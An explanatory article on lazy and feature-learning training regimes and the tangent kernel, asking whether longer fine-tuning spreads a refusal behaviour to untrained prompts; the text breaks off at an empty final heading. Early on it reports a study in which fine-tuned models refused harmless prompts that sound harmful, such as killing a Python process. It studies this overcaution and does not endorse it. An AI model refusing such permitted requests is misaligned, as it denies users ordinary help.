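# Lazy and feature-learning training, and whether the breadth of a trained behaviour can grow with training

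## What are lazy training, feature learning and the breadth of a behaviour?

Lazy training and feature learning are two regimes in which a neural network can learn. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, or weights, and training changes them in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. In the lazy regime, the network fits the examples while its internal measure of how similar inputs are stays almost as it was at the start. In the feature-learning regime, which many papers call the rich regime, that measure changes during training. The distinction comes from the mathematical theory of deep learning. It bears on whether training a language model more on the same examples only strengthens a behaviour or also spreads it to new kinds of input.

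Suppose a developer takes a language model that answers nearly everything and fine-tunes it, which means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In this set, every prompt asks how to make a bomb and every reply is a refusal. After some training, the model refuses most such requests. It may also have begun to refuse requests for help writing ransomware, which the fine-tuning set never mentions. If the developer keeps training on the same bomb requests, the model's refusals of those requests will grow firmer. It is much less obvious whether the model will also come to refuse kinds of request that it had hardly ever refused before.

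Some spread of this sort happens in practice. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open language models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals. The two larger models gave safe responses to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but the models also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing a plain question about how hurricanes form rose to about 10% in the early and middle phases of training. The answered prompts in the training mix push down refusal on ordinary questions, so this experiment is a less clean test of spread than the bomb example, where every training example pushes the same way.

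### How a training step on one prompt moves another

Write $p(x)$ for the probability that the model refuses prompt $x$. Lu and colleagues obtain such a number by adding up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal phrases. It is easier to work with the log-odds of refusal,

$$z(x)=\log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)},$$

because a probability near 0 or 1 hardly moves even when the model's underlying score moves a good deal. A rise of 1 in log-odds takes a refusal probability of 50% to 73%, but one of 2% only to about 5%.

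The gradient $\nabla z(x)$ lists, for each parameter, how fast $z(x)$ would rise if that parameter rose a little. Now train on a single bomb request $x$ whose correct reply is a refusal. The usual loss is $-\log p(x)$, and gradient descent moves the parameters $\theta$ a small distance in the direction that lowers it fastest. With a learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of the step, the update works out as

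$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\eta\,(1-p(x))\,\nabla z(x).$$

The factor $1-p(x)$ is the remaining error, and it shrinks as the model learns to refuse. The same parameters also produce the model's response to every other prompt. For a second prompt $x'$, the change in log-odds is, to first order, the gradient at $x'$ multiplied into the change in the parameters:

$$z_{\text{new}}(x')-z(x')\;\approx\;\eta\,(1-p(x))\;\nabla z(x')\cdot\nabla z(x).$$

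The inner product at the end is the tangent kernel, $K(x',x)=\nabla z(x')\cdot\nabla z(x)$. It is large when the parameters that raise refusal on the bomb request also raise it on the other prompt, and zero when the two gradients are at right angles. If it is negative, learning to refuse one prompt makes refusal of the other less likely. Suppose the bomb request has a kernel of 4 with itself, 2 with a ransomware request and 0.4 with the hurricane question. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a refusal probability of 12%, one step raises the log-odds of refusal on the three prompts by about 0.35, 0.18 and 0.035.

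With many training examples the contributions add up. George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, give the general form for any network output $f$, with inputs $x_i$ and losses $\ell_i$:

$$f_{t+1}(x)\approx f_t(x)-\eta\sum_{i} K_t(x,x_i)\,\nabla \ell_i .$$

The loss depends only on the training inputs, and the kernel controls how training on them affects the model's outputs on all other inputs. The kernel's values over all pairs of inputs therefore determine which inputs the model treats as alike when it learns, and together they make up its similarity structure. A person might not consider the same inputs alike, as the Python question shows.

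A real language model has a score for each of many thousands of possible next tokens (words or word fragments), so the kernel for a pair of prompts is a large matrix rather than one number. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derives the corresponding step formula for networks that output probabilities over several classes, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the approach to language-model fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues looked only at the first token of the reply, reasoning that it largely determines whether a refusal follows, and approximated the overall size of the matrix. They found high values between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts. Because a size has no sign, these values show that two prompts are strongly coupled but not in which direction one pushes the other. They also trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's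 step separately, whereas the formula above describes plain gradient descent. The plain kernel therefore only approximates how learning spreads in their setting, even for very small steps.

### The linearised model and the two regimes

The step formula holds at any moment of training, but the gradients in it depend on the current parameters. Once the parameters have moved, the kernel may have moved too. To see what training would do if it did not, one can replace the network by its first-order expansion around the starting weights $\theta_0$:

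$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This is the linearised model, which is a straight-line function of the parameters but can still be a complicated function of the input. Its gradient with respect to the parameters is the same at every parameter value, so its tangent kernel never changes.

Any smooth model follows its linearised version closely at the start of training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the name "lazy training" to the less expected case in which the two stay close until training stops. The tangent kernel stays nearly constant in the lazy regime. In the feature-learning regime, the internal representations, meaning the activity of the network's hidden units, change substantially, and the tangent kernel changes with them. Theorists still argue over what else should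 count as feature learning, but Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, report agreement that, at a minimum, the hidden activity on a given input must move from its starting value. They compare lazy training to bending a material with a small force, after which it springs back with its internal structure intact, and feature learning to applying a larger force that deforms it permanently.

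A network can learn a task while its gradients barely change, as a model with one weight shows. Let the output be $f(w)=\alpha(w^2-1)$, start at $w=1$ so that the output is 0, and train towards an output of 1. The slope of the output in $w$ is $2\alpha w$, and the tangent kernel is that slope squared. If $\alpha=1$, the weight has to grow to about 1.41 and the kernel doubles from 4 to 8. If $\alpha=100$, the weight only has to grow to about 1.005 and the kernel grows by 1%. Both models end at an output of 1. In a large network, width can have the same effect as a large $\alpha$, because many weights each move slightly and their movements add up to a large change in the output.

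A single weight can change only the kernel's overall size. With many weights, some grow more than others, so the kernel's values also change relative to one another. The relative change is what matters for the spread of a behaviour, because it alters which inputs are alike.

### What sets the regime when training starts from random weights

The effect of width was studied first. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel and studied networks as the width of their hidden layers grows without limit. In a network of finite width, the kernel is random at the start, because the weights are, and it changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width limit, under their scaling of the weights, the kernel is deterministic at the start and stays constant during training. Training such a network amounts to kernel regression, a classical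 method, with a measure of similarity between inputs that is not learned from the data.

Chizat and colleagues then argued that width as such was not the cause. For training with a squared-error loss they derived a quantity

$$\kappa=\frac{\|f_0-y\|\;\|D^2f_0\|}{\|Df_0\|^2},$$

where $\|f_0-y\|$ is how far the starting output lies from the target, $\|Df_0\|$ measures the slope of the output in the parameters and $\|D^2f_0\|$ its curvature. When $\kappa$ is much smaller than 1, the slope barely changes over the distance training has to cover, and training is lazy. (The condition is sufficient; training can be lazy without it.) In the one-weight model $\kappa=1/(2\alpha)$, which gives 0.5 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.005 for $\alpha=100$.

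Multiplying the network's output by a factor $\alpha$ scales the slope and the curvature equally. Because $\kappa$ divides the curvature by the square of the slope, it falls as $1/\alpha$, provided the starting output stays near zero. Simon and colleagues reproduce a small experiment of Chizat's in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a target network with three. At $\alpha=0.1$ the weights grow and gather around the three directions that the target uses, whereas at $\alpha=30$ they hardly move, although the loss still falls. Using smaller labels also makes training lazier, because the output has less distance to cover.

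Larger initial weights act like a larger output factor. In a network of $q$ layers without bias terms and with suitable activation functions, multiplying every starting weight by $\lambda$ has the same effect as multiplying the output by $\lambda^q$, so doubling the starting weights of a three-layer network is like multiplying its output by 8. *Get rich quick* (2024) shows that networks with the same overall weight scale can fall into different regimes if that scale is distributed differently across their layers, and that in nonlinear networks an unbalanced start across layers can lead to either regime.

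Widening a network can also make training lazy, depending on how its output is scaled. For a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units and an output factor $\alpha(m)$, Chizat and colleagues bound the expected $\kappa$, up to a constant, by $m^{-1/2}+1/(m\,\alpha(m))$. If the factor is $1/\sqrt m$, as in the usual scaling, both terms approach zero as the network widens, and training becomes lazy. If it is $1/m$, the second term stays at 1 at any width, and the units keep learning features.

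Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, varied both the width $h$ and the output factor $\alpha$ of networks with three hidden layers, which they trained to sort images of clothing into two groups. The output factor ranged over eleven orders of magnitude. They measured how far the kernel had moved by the end of training, relative to its starting size. The results for different widths fell on one curve when plotted against $\sqrt h\,\alpha$. The kernel hardly moved well above the crossover, but around it the change was about as large as the kernel itself. Because of this scaling, a network a hundred times wider crosses over at an output factor ten times smaller.

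The curve is smooth, so the regimes are better thought of as two ends of a scale. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, describes the scale by the size of the change in the hidden activity. This change grows with width $n$ as $n^r$, for some $r$ between 0 and 1/2, while the activity itself has size $\sqrt n$. Ignoring constants, the activity in a layer of 10,000 units therefore changes by about 1% at the lazy end, 10% halfway and 100% at the rich end. The transition becomes abrupt only in the limit of infinite width. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) and *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) also move networks along the scale by adjusting a single number. Results on which end performs better are mixed. Chizat and colleagues trained a standard image network to 89.7% test accuracy and its linearised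 counterpart to 61.7%, but Geiger and colleagues found that fully connected networks mostly did better when lazy.

A network can also change regime during a single run. Geiger and colleagues found that even feature-learning networks train almost linearly at first, up to a time proportional to $\sqrt h\,\alpha$, after which the kernel starts to change substantially. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) uses this change of regime to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but performs well on new data only much later. In this account, the network first fits the data with its initial features, then learns better ones from the same data. Raising the output factor lengthened the delay between fitting the training data and performing well on new data. A short run on its own is therefore poor evidence of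 what a long run will do.

All of this applies to training from random starting weights. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, and whether it is lazy or feature-learning also depends on the scale of those weights, the task and the fine-tuning method.

Geiger and colleagues' measure of the kernel's movement counts any change, including uniform growth. George and colleagues used kernel alignment, which works like the cosine of an angle. It stays at 1 if every value of the kernel doubles, and drops only when some values change relative to others. In an image classifier, alignment stayed close to 1 throughout training with an output factor of 100, but fell steadily with the ordinary factor of 1. Alignment is more informative about how a behaviour spreads, because doubling the kernel doesn't change which inputs it treats as alike.

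### Strength, response profile and breadth

To ask whether a behaviour has spread, one has to separate how strong it has become from how far it reaches. Let $z_0(x)$ be the log-odds of refusal before fine-tuning and $z_t(x)$ the log-odds after $t$ steps. Let $T$ be a set of trained prompts, which are prompts of the kinds in the fine-tuning data (here, bomb requests), and $U$ a stated set of untrained prompts, whose kinds the data do not contain. Then

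$$S_t=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\bigl(z_t(x)-z_0(x)\bigr),\qquad r_t(x)=\frac{z_t(x)-z_0(x)}{S_t},\qquad B_t(U)=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U}r_t(x).$$

The strength $S_t$ is the average change in log-odds on trained prompts. The response profile $r_t$ gives the change on every prompt as a fraction of the strength, and the breadth $B_t(U)$ is the average of the profile over the untrained prompts in $U$. The profile is meaningful only when the strength is clearly above zero. Its values are negative on prompts where training has made refusal less likely, and they can exceed 1.

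After one small step on a single prompt $x$, the learning rate and the error cancel, so the profile at $x'$ is $K(x',x)/K(x,x)$. With the kernel values given earlier, the profile is 0.5 for the ransomware request and 0.1 for the hurricane question.

The table below continues the example with invented figures for one prompt of each sort. Before fine-tuning, the model refuses the bomb request with a probability of 12%, the ransomware request with 5% and the hurricane question with 0.2%. Each cell gives the change in the log-odds of refusal from before fine-tuning, followed by the resulting refusal probability. $U$ contains both untrained prompts.

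| Stage of training | Bomb request (trained) | Ransomware request (untrained) | Hurricane question (untrained) | Strength | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | +2.0, 50% | +1.0, 12% | +0.2, 0.3% | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| Late, profile unchanged | +6.0, 98% | +3.0, 50% | +0.6, 0.5% | 6.0 | 0.30 |
| Late, profile wider | +6.0, 98% | +4.8, 86% | +0.6, 0.5% | 6.0 | 0.45 |

In the second row every change has tripled, so the breadth is the same, although the model now refuses the ransomware request half the time, up from 12%, and a user would surely say that refusal had spread. In the third row the change on the ransomware request has grown relative to the change on the bomb request, and the profile at the ransomware request has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. The breadth also depends on the choice of $U$. Over the ransomware request alone it rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and over the hurricane question alone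 it stays at 0.1. A developer would probably welcome growth over dangerous requests and regret it over harmless ones, so a statement about breadth means little without the set of prompts it covers.

The question is whether the response profile can widen as the number of training steps increases, with the starting model, training examples and training method held fixed. Widening means that $B_{t_2}(U)>B_{t_1}(U)$ for some $t_2$ later than $t_1$. While the strength is rising, this happens exactly when the ratio of training's effect on the untrained prompts to its effect on the trained ones is larger between $t_1$ and $t_2$ than it was over all the training before $t_1$. In the third row of the table, the ransomware request gains 3.8 in late training while the bomb request gains 4.0, a ratio of 0.95 compared with 0.5 earlier. If the tangent kernel stays fixed, as in lazy training, this ratio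 can change little or not at all. If the kernel changes, a training step on a bomb request can affect the ransomware request more, or less, late in training than it did early on.

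## Why can a fixed kernel not widen a behaviour by itself?

If the tangent kernel stays fixed and there is only one training example, the response profile cannot change, however long training lasts. With several training examples it can change somewhat, because the model learns some of them faster than others, but the starting kernel and the training data still determine every profile the model passes through, including the final one. Adding new kinds of prompt to the data can widen a behaviour a good deal, even if the kernel stays fixed.

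### One training example

Suppose that the only training example is the bomb request $x$, with a refusal as the correct reply, and that the model is exactly linear in its parameters. Write $\ell'(z_s(x))$ for the slope of the loss at step $s$ and $\eta_s$ for the learning rate at that step. The step formula then holds without approximation at every other prompt $x'$:

$$z_{s+1}(x')-z_s(x')=-\eta_s\,\ell'(z_s(x))\,K(x',x).$$

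Only the kernel value depends on $x'$, and it is the same at every step. Adding up the first $t$ steps therefore gives

$$z_t(x')-z_0(x')=A_t\,K(x',x),\qquad A_t=-\sum_{s<t}\eta_s\,\ell'(z_s(x)).$$

The change on the bomb request itself is $A_t\,K(x,x)$. Dividing one change by the other removes $A_t$:

$$\frac{z_t(x')-z_0(x')}{z_t(x)-z_0(x)}=\frac{K(x',x)}{K(x,x)}.$$

The left side is the response profile at $x'$, and it does not change during training. The loss, the learning rate and the length of training affect only the amplitude $A_t$. Momentum, which adds a share of the previous step to each new one, does not change the profile either, because every step still moves the parameters along the single direction $\nabla z(x)$.

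In the earlier example, the bomb request has a kernel value of 4 with itself and 2 with the ransomware request. If training raises the first by 6, it therefore raises the second by 3, whatever loss the developer uses and whenever they stop.

In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) used this ratio, for a single small step, to define how similar two inputs are to a network. They point out that the measure is not symmetric. If the ransomware request has a kernel of 2.5 with itself, training on the bomb request moves the ransomware request half as far as it moves the bomb request, but training on the ransomware request moves the bomb request 0.8 times as far as it moves the ransomware request.

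He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, showed that in a network with one hidden layer and random weights, the ratio depends on how closely the two inputs point in the same direction and on how many hidden units are active on both. In lazy training the set of active units barely changes, so the ratio stays nearly constant. He and Su also trained small networks on points arranged in two artificial shapes. The further apart two points lay along the shape, the smaller the relative change, with correlations of −0.97 and −0.92. In networks of the same size without nonlinear units, the correlations were only −0.48 and −0.14.

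The argument carries over to pretrained models if their gradients stay nearly fixed during fine-tuning. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) defines kernel behaviour by two conditions. The first-order expansion must describe each step well, and the gradient at any input must stay close to its pretrained value. When both hold, each step changes the output at every input by a common factor times a fixed kernel value, which is all the argument requires. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable from a pretrained start in sufficiently wide networks, including transformer decoders. It does not establish whether the models people fine-tune in practice are wide enough.

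### Several training examples

A real fine-tuning set has many prompts, and they affect one another. The squared-error loss allows an exact solution. Let $X$ stand for the training prompts, $y$ for their target scores, $f_0$ for their scores before fine-tuning and $K$ for the matrix of kernel values among them. Let $t$ be the learning rate times the number of steps, with steps small enough to treat training as continuous. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, give a solution that amounts to

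$$\Delta(x,t)=K(x,X)\,K^{-1}\,\bigl(I-e^{-Kt}\bigr)\,(y-f_0),$$

where $\Delta(x,t)$ is the change in the score at any prompt $x$, trained or not.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The vector $y-f_0$ is the gap training must close on each training prompt. Multiplying it by $I-e^{-Kt}$ gives the part of the gap closed by time $t$, which starts at zero and approaches the whole gap as training continues. The inverse $K^{-1}$ converts these changes in score into the total push each training prompt has given the parameters. It also prevents double counting, so two nearly identical training prompts split the push between them instead of moving their neighbours twice as far. $K(x,X)$ then converts the pushes into a change in score on the prompt $x$. With a single training example, the formula reduces to the fixed ratio times an amplitude.

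The matrix exponential hides the fact that matters most for breadth, which is that training closes different parts of the gap at different speeds. Jacot and colleagues separated the parts by splitting the gap into the principal components of the kernel. A component is a pattern $v_j$ of gaps across the training prompts that shrinks during training without changing its shape. It shrinks as $e^{-\lambda_j t}$, where $\lambda_j$ is the corresponding eigenvalue of $K$. If $c_j$ is the amount of that pattern in the starting gap, the solution becomes

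$$\Delta(x,t)=\sum_j c_j\,\bigl(1-e^{-\lambda_j t}\bigr)\,\varphi_j(x),\qquad \varphi_j(x)=\frac{K(x,X)\,v_j}{\lambda_j}.$$

Each $\varphi_j$ is a fixed pattern over all possible prompts, and the response profile at any moment is a weighted sum of these patterns. Training fits the fast patterns first. Near the start, $\varphi_j$ has a weight proportional to $c_j\lambda_j$, and at the end its weight is $c_j$. The early profile therefore gives the fast patterns more relative weight than the final profile does.

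If the gap consists of a single component, there are no other components to mix with it, so the profile never changes. This happens, for instance, if the training prompts are all bomb requests with the same starting score, the same target and the same kernel value with themselves, and every pair is equally similar. Jacot and colleagues tested the single-component case on 512 images of handwritten digits. They set the target to the starting output plus a multiple of the kernel's second component and trained networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units per layer. In theory the outputs should move towards the target in a straight line, and wider networks strayed less from that line.

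A lazy network can learn some components much faster than others. In the same experiment, the largest eigenvalue was 0.0457, about 42 times the next largest, 0.00108. By the time a lazy network has learned 99% of the first component, it has learned only about 10% of the second. The first component was almost the same on every image, so it raises or lowers all outputs together, which is about as broad as a pattern can be. If a language model's kernel has a similar leading component and all the training prompts have the same target, most of the gap lies along that component and the profile should hardly change. With mixed targets, much more of the gap lies along the slower components, because those components differ between training prompts.

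The targets affect how much of each component the model has to learn, but under a fixed kernel they don't affect how fast the model learns it. George and colleagues proved this for a simple model that they could solve in both the lazy and feature-learning regimes. In the lazy regime, the learning speed of each component depended only on the inputs and the starting weights, while with feature learning it also depended on the targets. They also built a data set whose examples the model learns in opposite orders in the two regimes.

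### A profile that narrows

Mixed targets can make a behaviour narrower as training goes on. Suppose the training set contains a bomb request, whose refusal score should rise by 1, and a question about how to make bath bombs, whose score should not change. Each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.8 with the other. A question about killing a Python process is not in the training set, and it has a kernel value of 0.5 with the bomb request and 0.6 with the bath-bomb question.

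One component raises the scores of both training prompts together and has an eigenvalue of 1.8. The other moves the two scores apart and has an eigenvalue of 0.2, so the model learns it nine times more slowly. The table gives the changes in score, then expresses the changes on the two harmless questions as fractions of the change on the bomb request.

| Time $t$ | Bomb request | Bath-bomb question | Bath-bomb question, relative | Python question (untrained), relative |
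|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| End | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

At first the model learns mainly that the refusal score should rise on anything that looks like a bomb request. Later it learns the difference between the two training prompts, which helps on the Python question because that question is a little more like the bath-bomb question than the bomb request. If the developer had trained only on the bomb request, the relative change on the Python question would have stayed at 0.50 throughout training.

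The score on the bath-bomb question rises to a peak of about 0.34 and then falls back, although its target did not require a rise. The early rise in refusal on the hurricane question in the experiment of Lu and colleagues, whose data also had mixed targets, may have a similar cause. They tracked the normalised size of the kernel between prompts throughout training, using 25 prompts of each sort, and found that it stayed fairly stable. An average could hide changes between particular pairs of prompts, but refusal can rise temporarily even if the kernel does not change.

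### A profile that widens

The opposite can happen when the model learns some training prompts faster than others. Suppose the training set contains a bomb request in English and one in Welsh, and both scores should rise by 1. For simplicity, let the kernel value between them be 0. The English request's kernel value with itself is 1 and the Welsh request's is only 0.1, so the model learns the Welsh one ten times more slowly. A ransomware request in Welsh, which is not in the training set, has a kernel value of 0.08 with the Welsh bomb request and 0 with the English one.

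| Time $t$ | English bomb request | Welsh bomb request | Welsh ransomware request (untrained) | Untrained relative to English | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| End | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last column divides by the average change on both trained prompts, as the definition of breadth requires. By that definition, the behaviour widened a great deal even though the kernel stayed fixed, so it is not true in general that lazy training only strengthens a behaviour.

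This happens simply because the model took longer to learn the Welsh bomb request, one of its training prompts, so refusal also rose later on similar prompts. The change on the Welsh ransomware request is 0.8 times the change on the Welsh bomb request at every moment, as the proof for one training example requires. A developer who watched only the English requests would see refusal finish rising there and then appear to spread by itself to ransomware in Welsh. Measuring the strength of refusal separately for each kind of trained prompt would show that it was still rising on the Welsh one.

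### An endpoint that one can compute in advance

Under a fixed kernel, widening of this sort has a limit. As $t$ grows, the exponential vanishes and the solution settles at

$$\Delta(x,\infty)=K(x,X)\,K^{-1}\,(y-f_0).$$

Everything on the right side is known before the first training step. In the two examples, the untrained prompts end at 0.06 and 0.80, and further training cannot change those values. This is why *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes generalisation in the lazy regime as a question of how well the initial kernel suits the task. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) relies on the same fact when it uses properties of the kernel to predict how well different fine-tuning choices will perform.

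With a fixed kernel, training cannot change the model's output on some prompts. Geiger and colleagues note that the learned function can then only move within the space spanned by the kernel functions of the training examples. If a prompt's gradient is orthogonal to every training gradient, the output on that prompt stays the same, however strongly the behaviour is trained. To change that output, training must either change the kernel, as feature learning can, or include different data.

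Lee and colleagues tested how well such advance calculations match real training. They trained a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units to tell horses from planes on 256 images. Using only the kernel at the starting weights, they closely predicted how individual outputs changed during training. They also trained a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, and its linearised version on all 50,000 training images from the same collection, and the two behaved alike. The error grew with the size of the data set and shrank with the width of the network. The agreement shows that the solution can describe practical networks, but it doesn't show that the solution describes fine-tuned language models, because these networks started from random weights.

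Language models train on a logarithmic loss rather than a squared one, and this loss has no finite target because the log-odds of a correct refusal can always rise further. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the parameters of a linear model grow without limit but settle into a fixed direction when the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the parameters gets every training example right. This direction has the largest margin, which means that it classifies the hardest training examples as firmly as is possible for parameters of a given length. In the linearised model the parameter change takes that direction, so the profile again has an endpoint that depends only on the starting gradients and the labels.

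It approaches that endpoint extremely slowly. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) gives the rate as $1/\log t$ and extends the result to large step sizes. In the Welsh example, suppose the model starts by refusing each prompt half the time and trains on the logarithmic loss. The change in log-odds on the untrained request, relative to that on the English bomb request, is then 0.09 at $t=1$, 0.26 at $t=30$, 0.53 at $t=1{,}000$ and 0.67 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$, still rising towards 0.8. So a profile that keeps widening long after the model has fitted its training data is not, on its own, evidence that the kernel has changed.

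### New kinds of data

The examples so far kept the training set fixed. Adding new kinds of prompt has a much stronger effect on breadth, even when the kernel stays the same. Suppose the behaviour can occur in many domains, such as requests about explosives, malware or poisons, and each prompt's gradient has two parts at right angles: a feature of size $s$ that all domains share, and one of size $d$ that is private to the prompt's domain. George and colleagues build the inputs in their solvable examples in much the same way. A prompt then has a kernel value of $s^2+d^2$ with itself and $s^2$ with a prompt from any other domain.

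Train on one prompt from each of $n$ domains, all with the same starting score and the same target. By symmetry each gives the parameters the same total push $A$. A trained prompt moves by its own push and by those of the other $n-1$ prompts, which comes to $A(ns^2+d^2)$. A prompt from a new domain has only the shared feature in common with the data and moves by $A\,ns^2$. Its response relative to the trained prompts is

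$$\frac{ns^2}{ns^2+d^2}.$$

If the shared and private features are equally large, the response in a new domain is 0.50 after training on one domain, 0.67 after two and 0.91 after ten. If the shared feature is only a third as large as the private one, the figures are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.53. The response does not depend on the amplitude $A$, so for any given set of domains it stays the same throughout training and for any loss. After a week of training on explosives, a developer would gain no breadth from a second week on explosives, but could gain a lot from a day on malware and poisons.

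Each additional domain strengthens the shared feature, while its private feature helps only that domain. With more domains, the shared feature therefore accounts for more of the change on every trained prompt, and that part of the change carries over to a new domain. If the domains share nothing, $s$ is 0 and adding more of them does not help.

More prompts from the same domain are a poor substitute. Give each prompt a third feature, of size $e$, for details that no other prompt has. With $m$ prompts from each of $n$ domains, the response in a new domain becomes

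$$\frac{ns^2}{ns^2+d^2+e^2/m}.$$

When all three features are equally large, training on one prompt gives a response of 0.33. Ten prompts from one domain raise it to 0.48, and more prompts from that domain can never raise it above 0.50. Ten prompts from ten different domains give 0.83. Extra prompts from the same domain average out the details of individual prompts, but not the feature private to that domain.

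### Where the proof stops

The exact ratio holds for a model with one output, but a language model has many, so its kernel for a pair of prompts is a matrix. Charpiat and colleagues show that, for a small step, the changes at $x'$ are those at $x$ multiplied by the matrix $K(x',x)K(x,x)^{-1}$. If the kernel stays fixed, the same matrix applies throughout training on one example, but the ratio for a single output can still change. Suppose that the change in the refusal score at $x'$ is 0.5 times the change in the refusal score at $x$ plus 0.2 times the change in the score for opening with a warning. If early training at $x$ raises only the refusal score, by 2, the ratio for refusal is 0.5. If the total changes at $x$ later reach 6 for refusal and 3 for a warning, the refusal score at $x'$ has risen by 3.6 and the ratio is 0.6. In the infinite-width limit of Jacot and colleagues, outputs do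 not interact in this way, so each keeps a fixed ratio.

The gradient of the log-odds of a refusal can also change during training even if the gradients of the underlying scores do not. A softmax computes probabilities from the scores of all tokens, so the log-odds depend on the refusal score and on every competing score. Their gradient weights each competing score's gradient by how likely that alternative currently is, and training changes these weights. The step formulas of Lu and colleagues and of *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* put this effect in a normalisation factor, separate from the kernel, that depends on the current probabilities at $x'$. With only two possible replies, the single alternative always has the same weight, so the log-odds avoid this problem.

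The optimiser also matters. Adam and its variants divide each parameter's step by a running measure of that parameter's past gradients. With many training prompts, this rescaling shifts as different prompts dominate the gradients, so the profile can drift even though the plain kernel stays fixed. A modified kernel can still describe the early part of such training. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, moves the parameters in a direction that need not be a combination of the training gradients, so it can change the model's response to prompts that the training data could not otherwise affect.

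The kernel of a finite network is never perfectly fixed, and small changes can add up. Lee and colleagues found this problem to be worse with the logarithmic loss, under which some scores keep growing late in training. If a network already differed substantially from its linearised version before this late phase, the gap between their outputs grew much larger during it. The fixed-kernel prediction therefore most needs checking in long fine-tuning runs.

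## How can feature learning widen a behaviour, and when does it narrow it?

Feature learning widens a behaviour when training strengthens features shared by trained and untrained prompts faster than features found only in the trained prompts. If the unshared features grow faster, the behaviour narrows. Both can happen on a fixed training set, and for one small network we can calculate exactly when each occurs.

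### A network that amplifies its features

The network is the diagonal linear network, which Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed in detail. Describe each prompt by a list of features, with $x_i$ for the size of feature $i$ in the prompt. The network's score for refusal is

$$f(x)=\sum_i \beta_i x_i,\qquad \beta_i=u_i^2-v_i^2 .$$

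The score is linear in the features, but the trainable parameters are $u_i$ and $v_i$, and the score depends on their squares. All of them start at the same value $\alpha$, so every $\beta_i$ starts at 0. The second parameter, $v_i$, allows negative weights. It also lets the score start at 0 without starting the parameters at 0, where they would never move.

Train on a single prompt $x$ with loss $\ell$, in steps small enough to treat as continuous. The gradients give

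$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=-2\,\ell'\,x_i\,u_i,\qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt}=2\,\ell'\,x_i\,v_i .$$

Each parameter changes at a rate proportional to its own current size, so it grows or shrinks exponentially. Let $z$ be $-4$ times the slope of the loss, added up over training so far. It starts at 0 and rises for as long as the score is below its target. Then $u_i^2=\alpha^2e^{x_iz}$ and $v_i^2=\alpha^2e^{-x_iz}$, and their difference is

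$$\beta_i=2\alpha^2\sinh(x_i z).$$

The function $\sinh y$ is close to $y$ when $y$ is small and to $e^y/2$ when $y$ is large. The starting scale $\alpha$ determines which approximation applies. If $\alpha$ is large, the score reaches the target with a tiny $z$. The weights are then $\beta_i\approx2\alpha^2x_iz$, proportional to the features, and training is lazy. If $\alpha$ is small, $z$ must grow large for the score to reach the target, and each weight grows roughly as $e^{x_iz}$. A feature that is slightly stronger in the training prompt then ends up with a much larger weight.

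The tangent kernel shows the same change. In this network it is

$$K(x',x'')=8\alpha^2\sum_i\cosh(x_iz)\,x'_i\,x''_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is still the feature's size in the training prompt. At the start every $\cosh$ is 1 and the kernel is an ordinary inner product. During training, features that are strong in the training prompt come to count for more in the comparison of any two prompts, while features that the training prompt lacks count for no more than before.

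Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe this as a "rich-get-richer" property of layered networks. In a two-layer network, the larger a weight in one layer, the faster the matching weight in the other layer changes, so each amplifies the other. With small starting weights, a feature stays near zero for a while and then rises abruptly. If several features have clearly different speeds, they can rise one after another, so a behaviour's breadth could stay level for some time and then change again.

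### One training prompt, worked in full

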